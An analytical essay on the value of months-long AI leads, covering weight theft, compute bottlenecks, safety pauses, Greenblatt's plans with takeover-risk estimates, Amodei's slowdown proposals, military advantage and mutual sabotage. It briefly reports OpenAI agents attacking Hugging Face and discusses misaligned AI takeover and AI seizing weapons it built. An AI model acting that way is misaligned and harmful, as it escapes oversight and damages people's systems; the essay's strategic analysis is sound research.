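software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

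If R&D compute stays the same, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor. Linch (2026) likewise argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the Manhattan Project's physicists wouldn't have built the bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

Tadepalli doubts that R&D compute stayed the same. A lab whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that this would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't show that R&D compute stayed the same, because a lab can use more chips for experiments without training its main models on more.

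The distinction matters for theft because a thief gets the extra labor but not the extra chips. If all of the 2.4 multiplier above comes from AI labor, a thief with enough chips to run the model could also become 2.4 times as fast. If Anthropic's R&D compute instead grew in step with its labor, each rose 2.4-fold, and labor alone would make the thief only 1.6 times as fast (2.4^0.55).

The thief also already has AI models, and Chinese ones are only months behind. If its own models make its research 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, switching to the stolen model would speed it up by a further 16 to 71 percent. AI 2027's "nearly 50 percent" is within that range, so it's a reasonable guess for the best models of late 2026. It was probably too high for a theft in early 2026 if Agent-1 made research 1.5 times as fast and Chinese labs already had useful AI help.

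### What the thief still has to supply

Running enough copies of a stolen model is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Giving 1,000 researchers that much on 250 working days would take $600 million worth of AI a year. Running a stolen model costs less than the list price, but the thief would still need many chips that it could otherwise use for experiments.

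The thief would also need software to run the model efficiently on those chips. OpenAI's agents did poorly at this kind of work, so the stolen model may not help much with this first task. But Chinese labs already run large models of their own, so the month that DeepCent needs in AI 2027 seems plausible.

Training a successor is harder. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and it trains Agent-2 on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. A thief gets the skills Agent-2 learned from this material but not the material itself. That gap could be serious, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The thief could have the stolen model write training examples, but a successor trained only to imitate them would have trouble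 surpassing that model.

Good judgment about what to try next is also scarce. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but it only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing a research direction, so DeepCent's own scientists still have to make those choices.

AI 2027's figure for China's share of world compute, 10 to 12 percent, is close to RAND's 2025 estimate. But China's real chips are spread across many companies, not pooled in one project as they are in the story, and some of the best-known labs have very few. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Alibaba or ByteDance would be better placed to use a stolen model, but they also need chips to serve their many customers. To match DeepCent, the Chinese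 government would have to bring several companies' chips together, which could easily take longer than copying the weights.

### Whether compute or labor limits research

How much a theft changes the race depends on how much faster a lab's research goes when it gets far more research labor but no more chips. If a year of research is six months of thinking and coding and six months of waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. People who think compute is the bottleneck expect a limit like this but disagree about how soon it takes effect.

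Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest versions of the view that limited compute prevents AI labor from speeding up research. He writes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress and that compute didn't prevent this. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the view. He became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating after that.

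Two weeks later, Tadepalli published an argument that weakens Davidson's. If Anthropic expanded its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive, labor alone didn't double the pace, and the strong bottleneck view could still be right. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. To decide between Davidson and Tadepalli, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's R&D compute grew.

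Another reason to think compute matters is that, according to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods that work better the more compute a lab uses for training. A thief with a small cluster could know all these methods and still benefit less from them than a lab with more compute. But Epoch AI also warns that estimates of software progress are very uncertain, and that some could change almost tenfold under weaker assumptions.

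Labor and compute become harder to separate once AI does most of the research, because AI labor runs on chips too. A thief with a third as many chips as the leader, divided the same way between AI labor and experiments, can run a third as many copies and a third as many experiments. In Greenblatt's model, its progress is a third as fast. AI 2027 roughly follows this rule. In August 2027, DeepCent has 38 to 50 percent of OpenBrain's compute and 40 percent of its multiplier.

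If labor is the limit and a moderate number of copies can do nearly all the useful thinking, a thief with a third of the chips might almost keep up. The table shows how long the leader would take to regain a six-month lead after a theft that made the two sides equal, if each side then advanced at a steady pace.

| Thief's pace compared with the leader's | Time until the leader is six months ahead again |
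|---|---|
| One third | 9 months |
| One half | 12 months |
| Nine tenths | 5 years |

If compute is the limit, the leader recovers from the theft in about a year. If labor is the limit, the race stays nearly even for a long time. When both sides are accelerating, the lead in months comes back more slowly, but more research gets done in each month. The evidence suggests that compute is more likely the limit. If a rival could keep up nine tenths of the leader's pace with a third of its chips, most of the leader's chips would add almost nothing, and labs that spend this much on compute clearly believe otherwise.

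### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model starts to lose value immediately. In AI 2027, Agent-2 never finishes training, and OpenBrain updates its weights every day, so a stolen copy is slightly out of date within a day. It loses more value when the leader trains a successor. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a model falls as far behind the company's best in six months as it used to in a year.

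A stolen model is useful to a rival until the rival could have built one as good itself. Suppose the rival is six months behind when it steals the weights, and needs a month to copy them and get them running. For the next five months, the stolen model is better than anything the rival could have built. If both sides progressed twice as fast, the rival could close the same gap in ability on its own in three months, and the month of preparation would leave only two.

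These periods limit how much research the thief can gain. If the model makes the thief's research 50 percent faster, five months of use yield two and a half months of extra progress, and two months of use yield one. After the weights are obsolete, the thief can keep what it learned and use the stolen model as a better starting point for its next one, but it can't keep getting the same benefit from one theft.

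A stolen model's useful life could get much shorter. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its study or see the redacted evidence. On such a path, a stolen model might be out of date within weeks for a rival that was also accelerating.

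If only the leader speeds up, however, the stolen model still falls behind the leader's newest one quickly, but a thief that starts six months behind and progresses half as fast as the leader would need a full year to build a model as good as the stolen one. A rival short of chips would therefore have the most to gain from stealing a model, even though it could make less use of it.

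## What a lead of months is worth for safety and for military power

### How a leader spends a lead

A developer that is six months ahead can stop improving its models and put its staff and chips into testing and alignment. Writers on AI safety call this spending or burning the lead, because a follower moving at the leader's earlier pace will catch up after six months. The leader could instead slow to half speed. The follower would then need twelve months to catch up, but the leader would make six months of progress in that time, so its later models would again be delayed by six months. Either way, the delay is as long as the lead, unless the follower changes pace or steals the leader's model.

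A leader can fit more safety work into a pause by taking it later, when AI has sped up the research. If AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, three months can fit as much of it as two and a half years did before. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary of a rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes a plan that delays the pause for this reason. By default, the leader pauses when its AI is capable enough to replace people in both AI research and safety research. It uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for that job. It saves the rest because the AI will need time to build its successors safely while competitors race.

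Greenblatt and Larsen see little point in waiting longer than that, because people couldn't check the work of smarter models fast enough to benefit from it. They would pause earlier if the leader seemed about to lose control of its models, or if its lead was long enough to allow a second pause later. Their timing depends on the leader noticing when it reaches the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold in mid-2026 before the company recognized it. Noticing a few weeks late would use up much of a two-month lead.

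### Plans for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt had already matched strategies to the time available, starting from how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. *AI 2040* uses similar letters for its branches.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
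| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited compute | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

By his own judgment, the risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The gap reflects how much he thinks time and willingness matter together. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the people who run and staff AI companies have the most influence.

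Plan C's two to nine months is close to the measured American lead over China, which most 2026 estimates put at three to eight months. But a company can use that lead to slow down only if its American competitors, which are usually even closer behind, slow down too. A company that paused alone for six months would probably fall behind several American rivals before any Chinese developer caught up.

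Greenblatt and Larsen write that even if a company has a lead of one to 12 months and is willing to use it, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan requires. They also discuss a leader that stops competing, lets others overtake it and gives them its safety research. They consider this politically almost impossible because chief executives want to stay ahead. They also worry that the new leader might not use the research.

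### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants more time than any company could gain by giving up its lead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for alignment. He argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of models might do. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

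Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. He thought models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This agrees with Greenblatt and Larsen's view that a month of delay is worth more later, though Amodei wants the slowdown to start before AI can take over the research.

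His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can verify them.

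If every American company slows down by the same amount, none of them loses its place to another, which solves the domestic half of the problem in Plan C. But it does nothing about China, and a six-month lead can't cover a delay of one to two years. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues in his second essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills for this purpose. This works if tighter chip controls stretch the lead toward the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or if China slows down as well. Otherwise, the United States would fall behind during the delay.

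In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Why theft matters more during a pause

A pause is the worst time for a leader to have its weights stolen. If China steals the leader's best model on the first day, the two sides are immediately level, and each day the pause continues puts the leader further behind. Harjas therefore thinks that insecure labs have no lead to use for safety work. He thinks the risk of theft also undercuts their usual reason for racing, which is to stay ahead of China.

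Greenblatt and Larsen see an advantage in the same weakness. If China's own research is slow and most of its progress comes from leaked American models and methods, the US would give up almost nothing by slowing down, because China would slow down too. Poor security would leave the US with no lead over China, but the US may still be able to set the pace for both countries. American companies could move only as fast as China would without their help, a policy the draft calls "China match".

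This fits Harjas's advice that the labs hold back until they are secure. But it requires the American companies to act together and China to depend on them heavily, and nobody has measured that dependence. If Chinese developers can make good progress alone, the slowdown would shrink the American lead after all, and the Americans might learn this only when the lead was gone.

### Whether leaders slow down by choice

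All of these plans assume that a leader will give up some of its advantage, which people who have worked at the leading labs often doubt. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers said that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. Coxon had seen both companies from the inside, but people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think poorly of how their company handles it.

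The companies can point to sacrifices they have made. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI held back Astra during a safety review. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act as it does.

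Most of these examples are delayed releases, which cost a company money but don't necessarily slow its research. A company that keeps a model to itself for six months can still use it to build the next one, so its research lead might grow. To use its lead for safety, it has to delay the next model as well. OpenAI came closer to doing this when it said tighter security after the Hugging Face attack would slow its research, but it did so only after an accident.

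Scientists have paused research together before. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the following February, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The pause lasted about seven months, as long as many of the leads in this debate. But the whole field paused at once, so nobody had to let a competitor catch up, and the biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

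Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that two of Amodei's competitors, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, responded favorably to his plan. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is currently in the lead. A joint slowdown would suit the leading company because it would keep the companies in the same order. That is a reason to have someone else set the pace, but a slowdown could still be a good idea.

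By December, the companies had agreed mostly to steps that would help outsiders observe their progress. OpenAI decided to allow some form of outside evaluation, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also published figures for how well its successive base models predict text and suggested them as a way to track progress. Companies would need a metric like this to agree to slow down by a given amount, but neither step commits OpenAI to slowing down.

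For any one company acting alone, the evidence supports the pessimists more than the optimists. It is less informative about a slowdown that the government enforces on all companies, which nobody has tried.

### The Gulf War comparison

A lead may also give a country military power. Aschenbrenner thinks even months could be decisive because, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains, superintelligence would speed up every field of science and technology. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better sensors defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might give as large a military advantage.

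You can work out how fast technology would have to advance for a short lead to open up a gap of that size:

| Lead on superintelligence | Speed of military progress needed for a gap of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 to 10 times the usual |
| 1 year | 20 to 30 times |
| 6 months | 40 to 60 times |
| 2 months | 120 to 180 times |

Aschenbrenner imagines the military advances of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual speed. At ten times, a lead of two to three years would create a technological gap of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would create a gap of five years, and a two-month lead a gap of less than two years. The Gulf War comparison therefore supports the longer leads in his range, but it gives little support to the claim that months are enough unless progress is much faster than he describes.

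An army can win a war with a smaller gap, and a single new weapon might matter more than the average age of its equipment. But the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and trained people to use. Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would complete projects that take human experts months or years, including weapons design. Even if he was right about the design work, building the weapons and training people to use them would still take a long time.

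### Hidden nuclear weapons

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, so they can threaten terrible retaliation even if their other forces are obsolete. To remove that threat, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of those weapons before launch, or shoot down whatever survived. Nuclear powers make this difficult by putting missiles on submarines that hide in the ocean and on trucks that keep moving.

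An attacker trying to destroy a country's nuclear forces has to succeed against almost every target. Suppose the country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.6 percent. If the chance of destroying each launcher were 99 percent, the chance of destroying all of them would still be only 37 percent. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

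Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and huge numbers of tiny drones might sneak in and disable them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had already argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensing and accuracy were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, even without superintelligence. The US Navy also tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War. So a hidden weapon isn't safe forever, and the 0.6 percent would be far too low if one breakthrough exposed all the launchers at once.

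In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani instead expect nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI, because finding every hidden weapon at nearly the same time would remain extremely hard. An AI can analyze faint signals better than people can, but it still needs sensors near enough to pick them up. The defender can respond with decoys, more launchers or a higher state of alert, and the attacker can't rehearse the real attack to find out whether its plan works.

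Their argument is stronger for a lead of months than for one of decades. The leader would have to invent the sensors, make them, place them across the oceans and trust them with its survival before the rival adapted. It would also have to be willing to start a nuclear war on the advice of an AI that had never been tested in a nuclear war.

### The time to build weapons and learn to use them

Ordinary weapons programs take much longer than any lead in these scenarios. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Much of that time is bureaucracy that a frightened government could cut. The Manhattan Project better shows how fast a government can move in a hurry, and it took about three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the first test. A project of that size would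 have to go six times as fast to finish within a six-month lead, and 18 times as fast to finish within two months.

Cheap weapons can be developed and produced more quickly. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion, and its engineers changed their designs within weeks as the Russians found ways to jam them. Software is quicker still, because a country can use a new hacking tool without building a factory. If a lead of months has a large military effect, it will probably be in cyberattacks first. Amodei's warning about computers across the internet suggests how much damage such attacks could do, though they wouldn't let a country occupy another or disarm its submarines.

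Armed forces also need time to learn how to use new weapons. Britain built the first real aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan made them central to naval war. In 1940, France and Britain had about as many tanks as Germany, and some of their tanks were better, but the German army had worked out how to use tanks together with aircraft and radio. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains such cases partly by how much an organization has to change before it can use an invention. Militaries adopt new weapons slowly when they would have to retrain their people and give up established ways of fighting.

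People who expect a decisive advantage can reasonably reply that the delays in these examples all come from human designers, factory workers, officials and soldiers, and that AI could do much of their work. Superhuman engineers could test most of a design in simulation. Robots could build the factories and then operate the weapons, so nobody would have to retrain an officer corps. In both AI 2027 and Veld's variation, AI directs much of the economy within months of superintelligence. If a country could do this, the history of aircraft carriers would be a poor guide to how quickly it could build and use new weapons.

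But the reply assumes a large robot industry, which the leader would first have to build with the factories it already has. Machines need metal and power, and real-world tests take a minimum amount of time no matter who designs them. AI research has the same problem, since thinking speeds up but experiments remain slow, and physical experiments are usually slower than computer ones. A two-month lead at the start of takeoff therefore looks too short to be decisive by itself. It could become decisive later if the leader pulled further ahead and had a year or two to turn better models into machines, so the rival's behavior during that time is important.

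### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals wouldn't leave the leader alone for that long. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was the executive behind the newspaper ad about winning the "AI War". They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

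The argument starts from the follower's position. If the leader builds superintelligence and controls it, the follower could be at its mercy. If the leader loses control, the follower could die with everyone else. Both outcomes are intolerable, so the follower has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could begin with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. Since each country knows the other can do this, neither should dare to make a sudden bid for dominance.

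The paper presents this as the situation the great powers are already in. It recommends that governments make the situation more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each step, placing data centers away from cities and letting each other inspect projects. If this account is right, a lead of months has little military value and may even be dangerous, because a rival would attack before the leader could use it.

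Critics have questioned almost every link in this argument. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, but under MAIM it would attack first because of what a rival's research might lead to. This could make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

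The follower also has to know when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but an AI project might pass the dangerous point with no change visible from outside the building. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argued that the line for acting would have to be clearer and come earlier in development to leave enough time for a response. But ordinary research would be more likely to cross an earlier line, and a government might be unwilling to risk war over such research.

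The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. Bombs can destroy chips, but copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge would probably survive elsewhere. The attack would then only delay the program, and the attacked country would have a strong reason to continue it in secret.

### What AI 2027 expects from sabotage

In the security supplement to AI 2027, Dean estimates how much each country could slow the other through cyberattacks in the race ending. The attacks start in 2026 with minor attempts to corrupt training data. After the theft of Agent-2, both sides attack more aggressively but try to stay hidden, because an undetected bug can delay a project for weeks or months. Later they care less about being discovered. The table includes the American advantage in hacking, which I express as the ratio between the lengths of tasks each side's AI can do.

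| Date | China slowed by | US slowed by | American hacking advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% | 2.4 times |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% | 4 times |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% | 50 times |

Only part of this rests on the January 2025 poll of ten security specialists. Dean asked them how large America's hacking advantage would have to be for sabotage to add at least one month to its lead within three months. The group's answer was about 23 times. A rival that loses one month in three is going a third slower, so a slowdown of 40 percent is a reasonable guess for an advantage of 50 times. Dean didn't ask about smaller advantages or about Chinese attacks on the United States, and he projected all the percentages himself, including the 5 percent.

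One of his examples doesn't match his percentages. In a footnote, Chinese sabotage in August cuts OpenBrain's multiplier by 10 percent, from 27.78 to 25. But in his table, the United States loses only 3 percent that month, and 10 percent is the figure for China. At 3 percent, the multiplier without sabotage would have been about 25.8. The slip has little effect on the story, but it is another reason not to treat the percentages as precise.

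Sabotage on this scale would lengthen an existing lead but would not create one. If the December rates lasted for three months, China would lose about 1.2 months of progress and the United States about 0.15, so the lead would grow by roughly a month. Dean gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1,000 in December and DeepCent 200. Without sabotage, by the method in his footnote, they would have about 1,050 and 330, and OpenBrain would still be progressing about three times as fast as DeepCent. He expects the effect of sabotage to fade in 2028, as both sides' defenses improve.

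These estimates are a problem for the deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which requires the follower to be able to stop the leader. In Dean's forecast, better AI makes the leader better at both hacking and defending itself, and China can slow American progress by only 5 percent when it most needs to stop the project. If that is roughly right, the follower can't rely on cyberattacks and would have to threaten data centers with missiles or drones. Its nuclear weapons would then give it some protection from retaliation, which is another reason their survival matters.

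The leader could also use force. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* lists ways to gain time for safety that include AI-designed missiles and drones for attacking data centers, and defenses that would weaken a rival's deterrent. It expresses hope that the most exotic weapons won't be necessary, and warns that a misaligned AI might take control of whatever it helped to build. A rival that saw such preparations would also have a stronger reason to strike first.

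### Whether China sees a lead as a threat

A government will risk war over a rival's lead only if it thinks the lead is decisive. Chinese opinion on this seems to be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view.

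jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If China's leaders think the same way, they may see an American lead of six months as a commercial problem, and the threat behind MAIM would be weak. If they come to share Aschenbrenner's view, the threat becomes more believable and the lead more dangerous to hold. Smith wants China to be properly scared, because fear of losing control of AI gives both governments a reason to cooperate. But fear of losing the race could push them toward sabotage, and the two fears may be hard to separate.

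Four days after the *Qiushi* article, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds few details. Neither side has said what it would do if the other came close to superintelligence first.

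## What happens to the conclusions when one assumption changes

AI 2027 is detailed enough that you can change one assumption, leave the others alone and work out what would follow. The calculations below don't come from any of the scenarios, and the people who wrote the scenarios might dispute some of them. They start from the committee's vote in October 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind, and test four conclusions that readers could draw from the story:

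- Competition prevents a pause, because the leader would lose its place.
- Security must come first, because a leader that can be robbed has no lead to use.
- Compute decides who wins once both sides have similar models.
- If the leader's AI is misaligned, the story ends in disaster.

### How long a leader can stand still

A leader that stops improving its models stays ahead until the follower has repeated the leader's most recent work. How long that takes depends on the lead and on the follower's pace:

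time the leader can stand still = lead ÷ follower's relative pace

The relative pace is the follower's speed over a stretch of research, divided by the leader's speed when it covered the same stretch.

| Lead | Follower at equal pace | Follower at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 months (the closest American rivals in 2026) | 0–2 months | 0–4 months |
| 2 months (DeepCent at the vote) | 2 months | 4 months |
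| 6 months (DeepCent if it had stolen nothing) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12–24 months (what Anthropic hopes for over China) | 12–24 months | 24–48 months |

DeepCent in August is as fast as OpenBrain was in June. If it speeds up as OpenBrain did, it will make the same progress in two months. If its multiplier stays at 10, it will need three and a half. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up about two months after the vote, so equal pace is the better guess. DeepCent does work at about half OpenBrain's pace in August, but that figure compares the two companies on the same date, so it doesn't by itself put DeepCent in the right-hand column.

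The rule leaves out three things that could shorten a pause, including the theft of model weights. If China steals the leader's best model during the pause, it catches up as soon as it gets the model running, however slow its own research is.

The follower may also get more compute. Suppose it is six months behind and works at half the leader's pace, so it would need a year to reach the leader's current level. If more compute doubles its pace after six months, it will need only nine months in total.

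The leader may also have to go back to a weaker model, as OpenBrain does. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, a level OpenBrain had passed in about July, so the switch sets it back roughly three months. That loss comes off the lead before the lead is divided by the rival's relative pace. A two-month lead disappears at once, while a six-month lead leaves three months if the rival moves at the leader's pace and six if it moves at half that pace.

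The slowdown ending also assumes that a leader needs only a few months to solve alignment. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The rule may explain why. With a two-month lead, a year's pause is possible only if the follower works at no more than a sixth of the leader's earlier pace, while with a six-month lead the follower can work at up to half that pace.

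### If China steals nothing, or steals more

Without the theft of Agent-2's weights, DeepCent would be at least six months behind, and perhaps more, because it would not have Agent-2's help. OpenBrain could go back to a safer model and still have about three months to spare. The argument that slowing down would give China the lead would be much weaker.

Even if China never stole anything, competition from other American companies could still prevent a voluntary pause. AI 2027 puts these companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so the closest could catch up just as OpenBrain finished changing models. If they were as close as real AI companies are to each other, OpenBrain would fall behind immediately. But the US government could deal with this competition more easily, because it can restrain American companies by law but would need a treaty or sabotage to restrain China.

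If its lead were longer, OpenBrain would still need security and would lose more from a theft. If a follower takes a month to put stolen weights to use, it gains one month if it was two months behind and five months if it was six months behind.

**Repeated theft.** Suppose China steals OpenBrain's newest model every three months and needs a month to get each one running. DeepCent is then one month behind on the day it starts to use a stolen model. If it works at half OpenBrain's pace, it falls another month and a half behind before the next one is running. Its lag varies between 1 and 2.5 months, so OpenBrain never builds a lead that would allow a long pause.

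Stealing weights helps a close follower only if the theft is quick. If copying takes three months, as AI 2027 projects for Agent-3, each model is four months old by the time DeepCent can use it, and a follower less than four months behind would gain nothing from it.

China can't steal a model that OpenBrain hasn't built. If most of China's progress came from stolen models, it would catch up during a pause and then slow down too. Repeated theft therefore makes a pause impossible only if China can also make fast progress by itself. Either way, repeated theft strengthens the case for security. It also makes compute more important, because two countries with the same models differ mainly in how many copies and experiments they can run.

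**Undetected theft.** The committee bases its vote on the lead it believes it has. If China had stolen Agent-4 without anyone noticing, the members might think they were six months ahead when the real lead was one month, which would make it easier to vote for a pause. If OpenBrain then made no progress for six months while DeepCent advanced at OpenBrain's earlier pace, OpenBrain would end up five months behind.

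A theft that nobody notices also doesn't provoke the retaliation that follows the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027, so it makes a pause politically easier but more dangerous. This variation is realistic, since Dean's panel thought the government had only about an even chance of discovering a theft within a month. A country planning a pause would need good evidence that its weights were still secret, as well as good security.

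**Strong distillation.** A follower that learns from the leader's products trails by the time the leader waits before releasing a model plus the time it takes to copy the model's capabilities. If the leader waits three months and copying takes two, the follower is five months behind without having stolen anything.

Closer competition among American companies could help China catch up. Lifland expects a closer race to shorten the delay between a company having a model internally and selling it. If that delay fell to one month, a follower that distilled the models on sale would be only three months behind.

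If a follower could learn from the leader's released models, a leader that paused could also stop releasing them, and the follower would have to make the remaining progress on its own. The leader would still have to protect its weights, but it would also have to limit access to its best model's answers. Compute would matter less while the leader kept selling its best models, because copying a result takes fewer experiments than discovering it.

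### Closer rivals, equal compute and a slower takeoff

**Closer domestic rivals.** If American competitors are zero to two months behind the leader and working at the same pace, the leader can pause for only zero to two months before they catch up, however far behind China is. Even if the United States secured the 12-to-24-month lead over China that Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in", no American company could use that lead to pause unless the others paused too.

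Lifland thinks a close race would make the companies trust each other less, because they would be racing each other as well as China. He also sees an advantage: several centers of power could check one another, making any one company less likely to take control. He isn't sure a close race would stay close. During a fast takeoff, a two-month lead is a wide gap in ability. A company with better AI can get more out of each chip, so it might buy chips from competitors, to whom they are worth less. A government that favored one company could also help it crush the others.

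More companies also give thieves more targets. If three companies each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping China out, there would be only a 51 percent chance that all three would succeed. When the companies are a month apart, stealing the worst-protected model is nearly as valuable as stealing the most capable one.

**Equal compute.** In AI 2027, DeepCent falls behind again after the theft mainly because it has about half of OpenBrain's compute. With equal compute, DeepCent would lose about a month getting Agent-2 to run and might fall no further behind. OpenBrain could then pause for about a month. A single theft could permanently remove OpenBrain's lead, which makes the case for security much stronger.

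The slowdown ending wouldn't work either. In it, OpenBrain recovers its lead by taking over other American companies' chips, and if China could match those chips, OpenBrain would have no obvious way to get ahead again. This optimistic ending therefore depends more on compute than on how long the lead is at the time of the vote.

The conclusion about ordinary safety rules depends much less on this assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety movement's concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. A company that works 2 percent more slowly for a year loses about a week. Even if both countries had the same compute, a week would matter only if they were nearly tied. But the estimate is of little use for judging a pause, which delays progress by a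 month for every month it lasts. The article points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

If takeoff were five times slower, OpenBrain would take 45 months instead of nine to get from automated coding to superintelligence. If every other part of the story stretched by the same factor, DeepCent would be ten months behind at the vote, and OpenBrain could pause for at least ten months before DeepCent caught up.

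However, the lag might not grow in a slower takeoff, because China would have more time to steal models, learn from published research and hire people who know the leader's methods. The real race of the past three years has been much slower than the takeoff in the story, and Chinese developers have usually stayed within a year of the leaders. If DeepCent's lag remained two months, OpenBrain could still pause for only two months before DeepCent caught up. But two months would be about 4 percent of the takeoff instead of 22 percent, so falling behind briefly would be less likely to settle the race.

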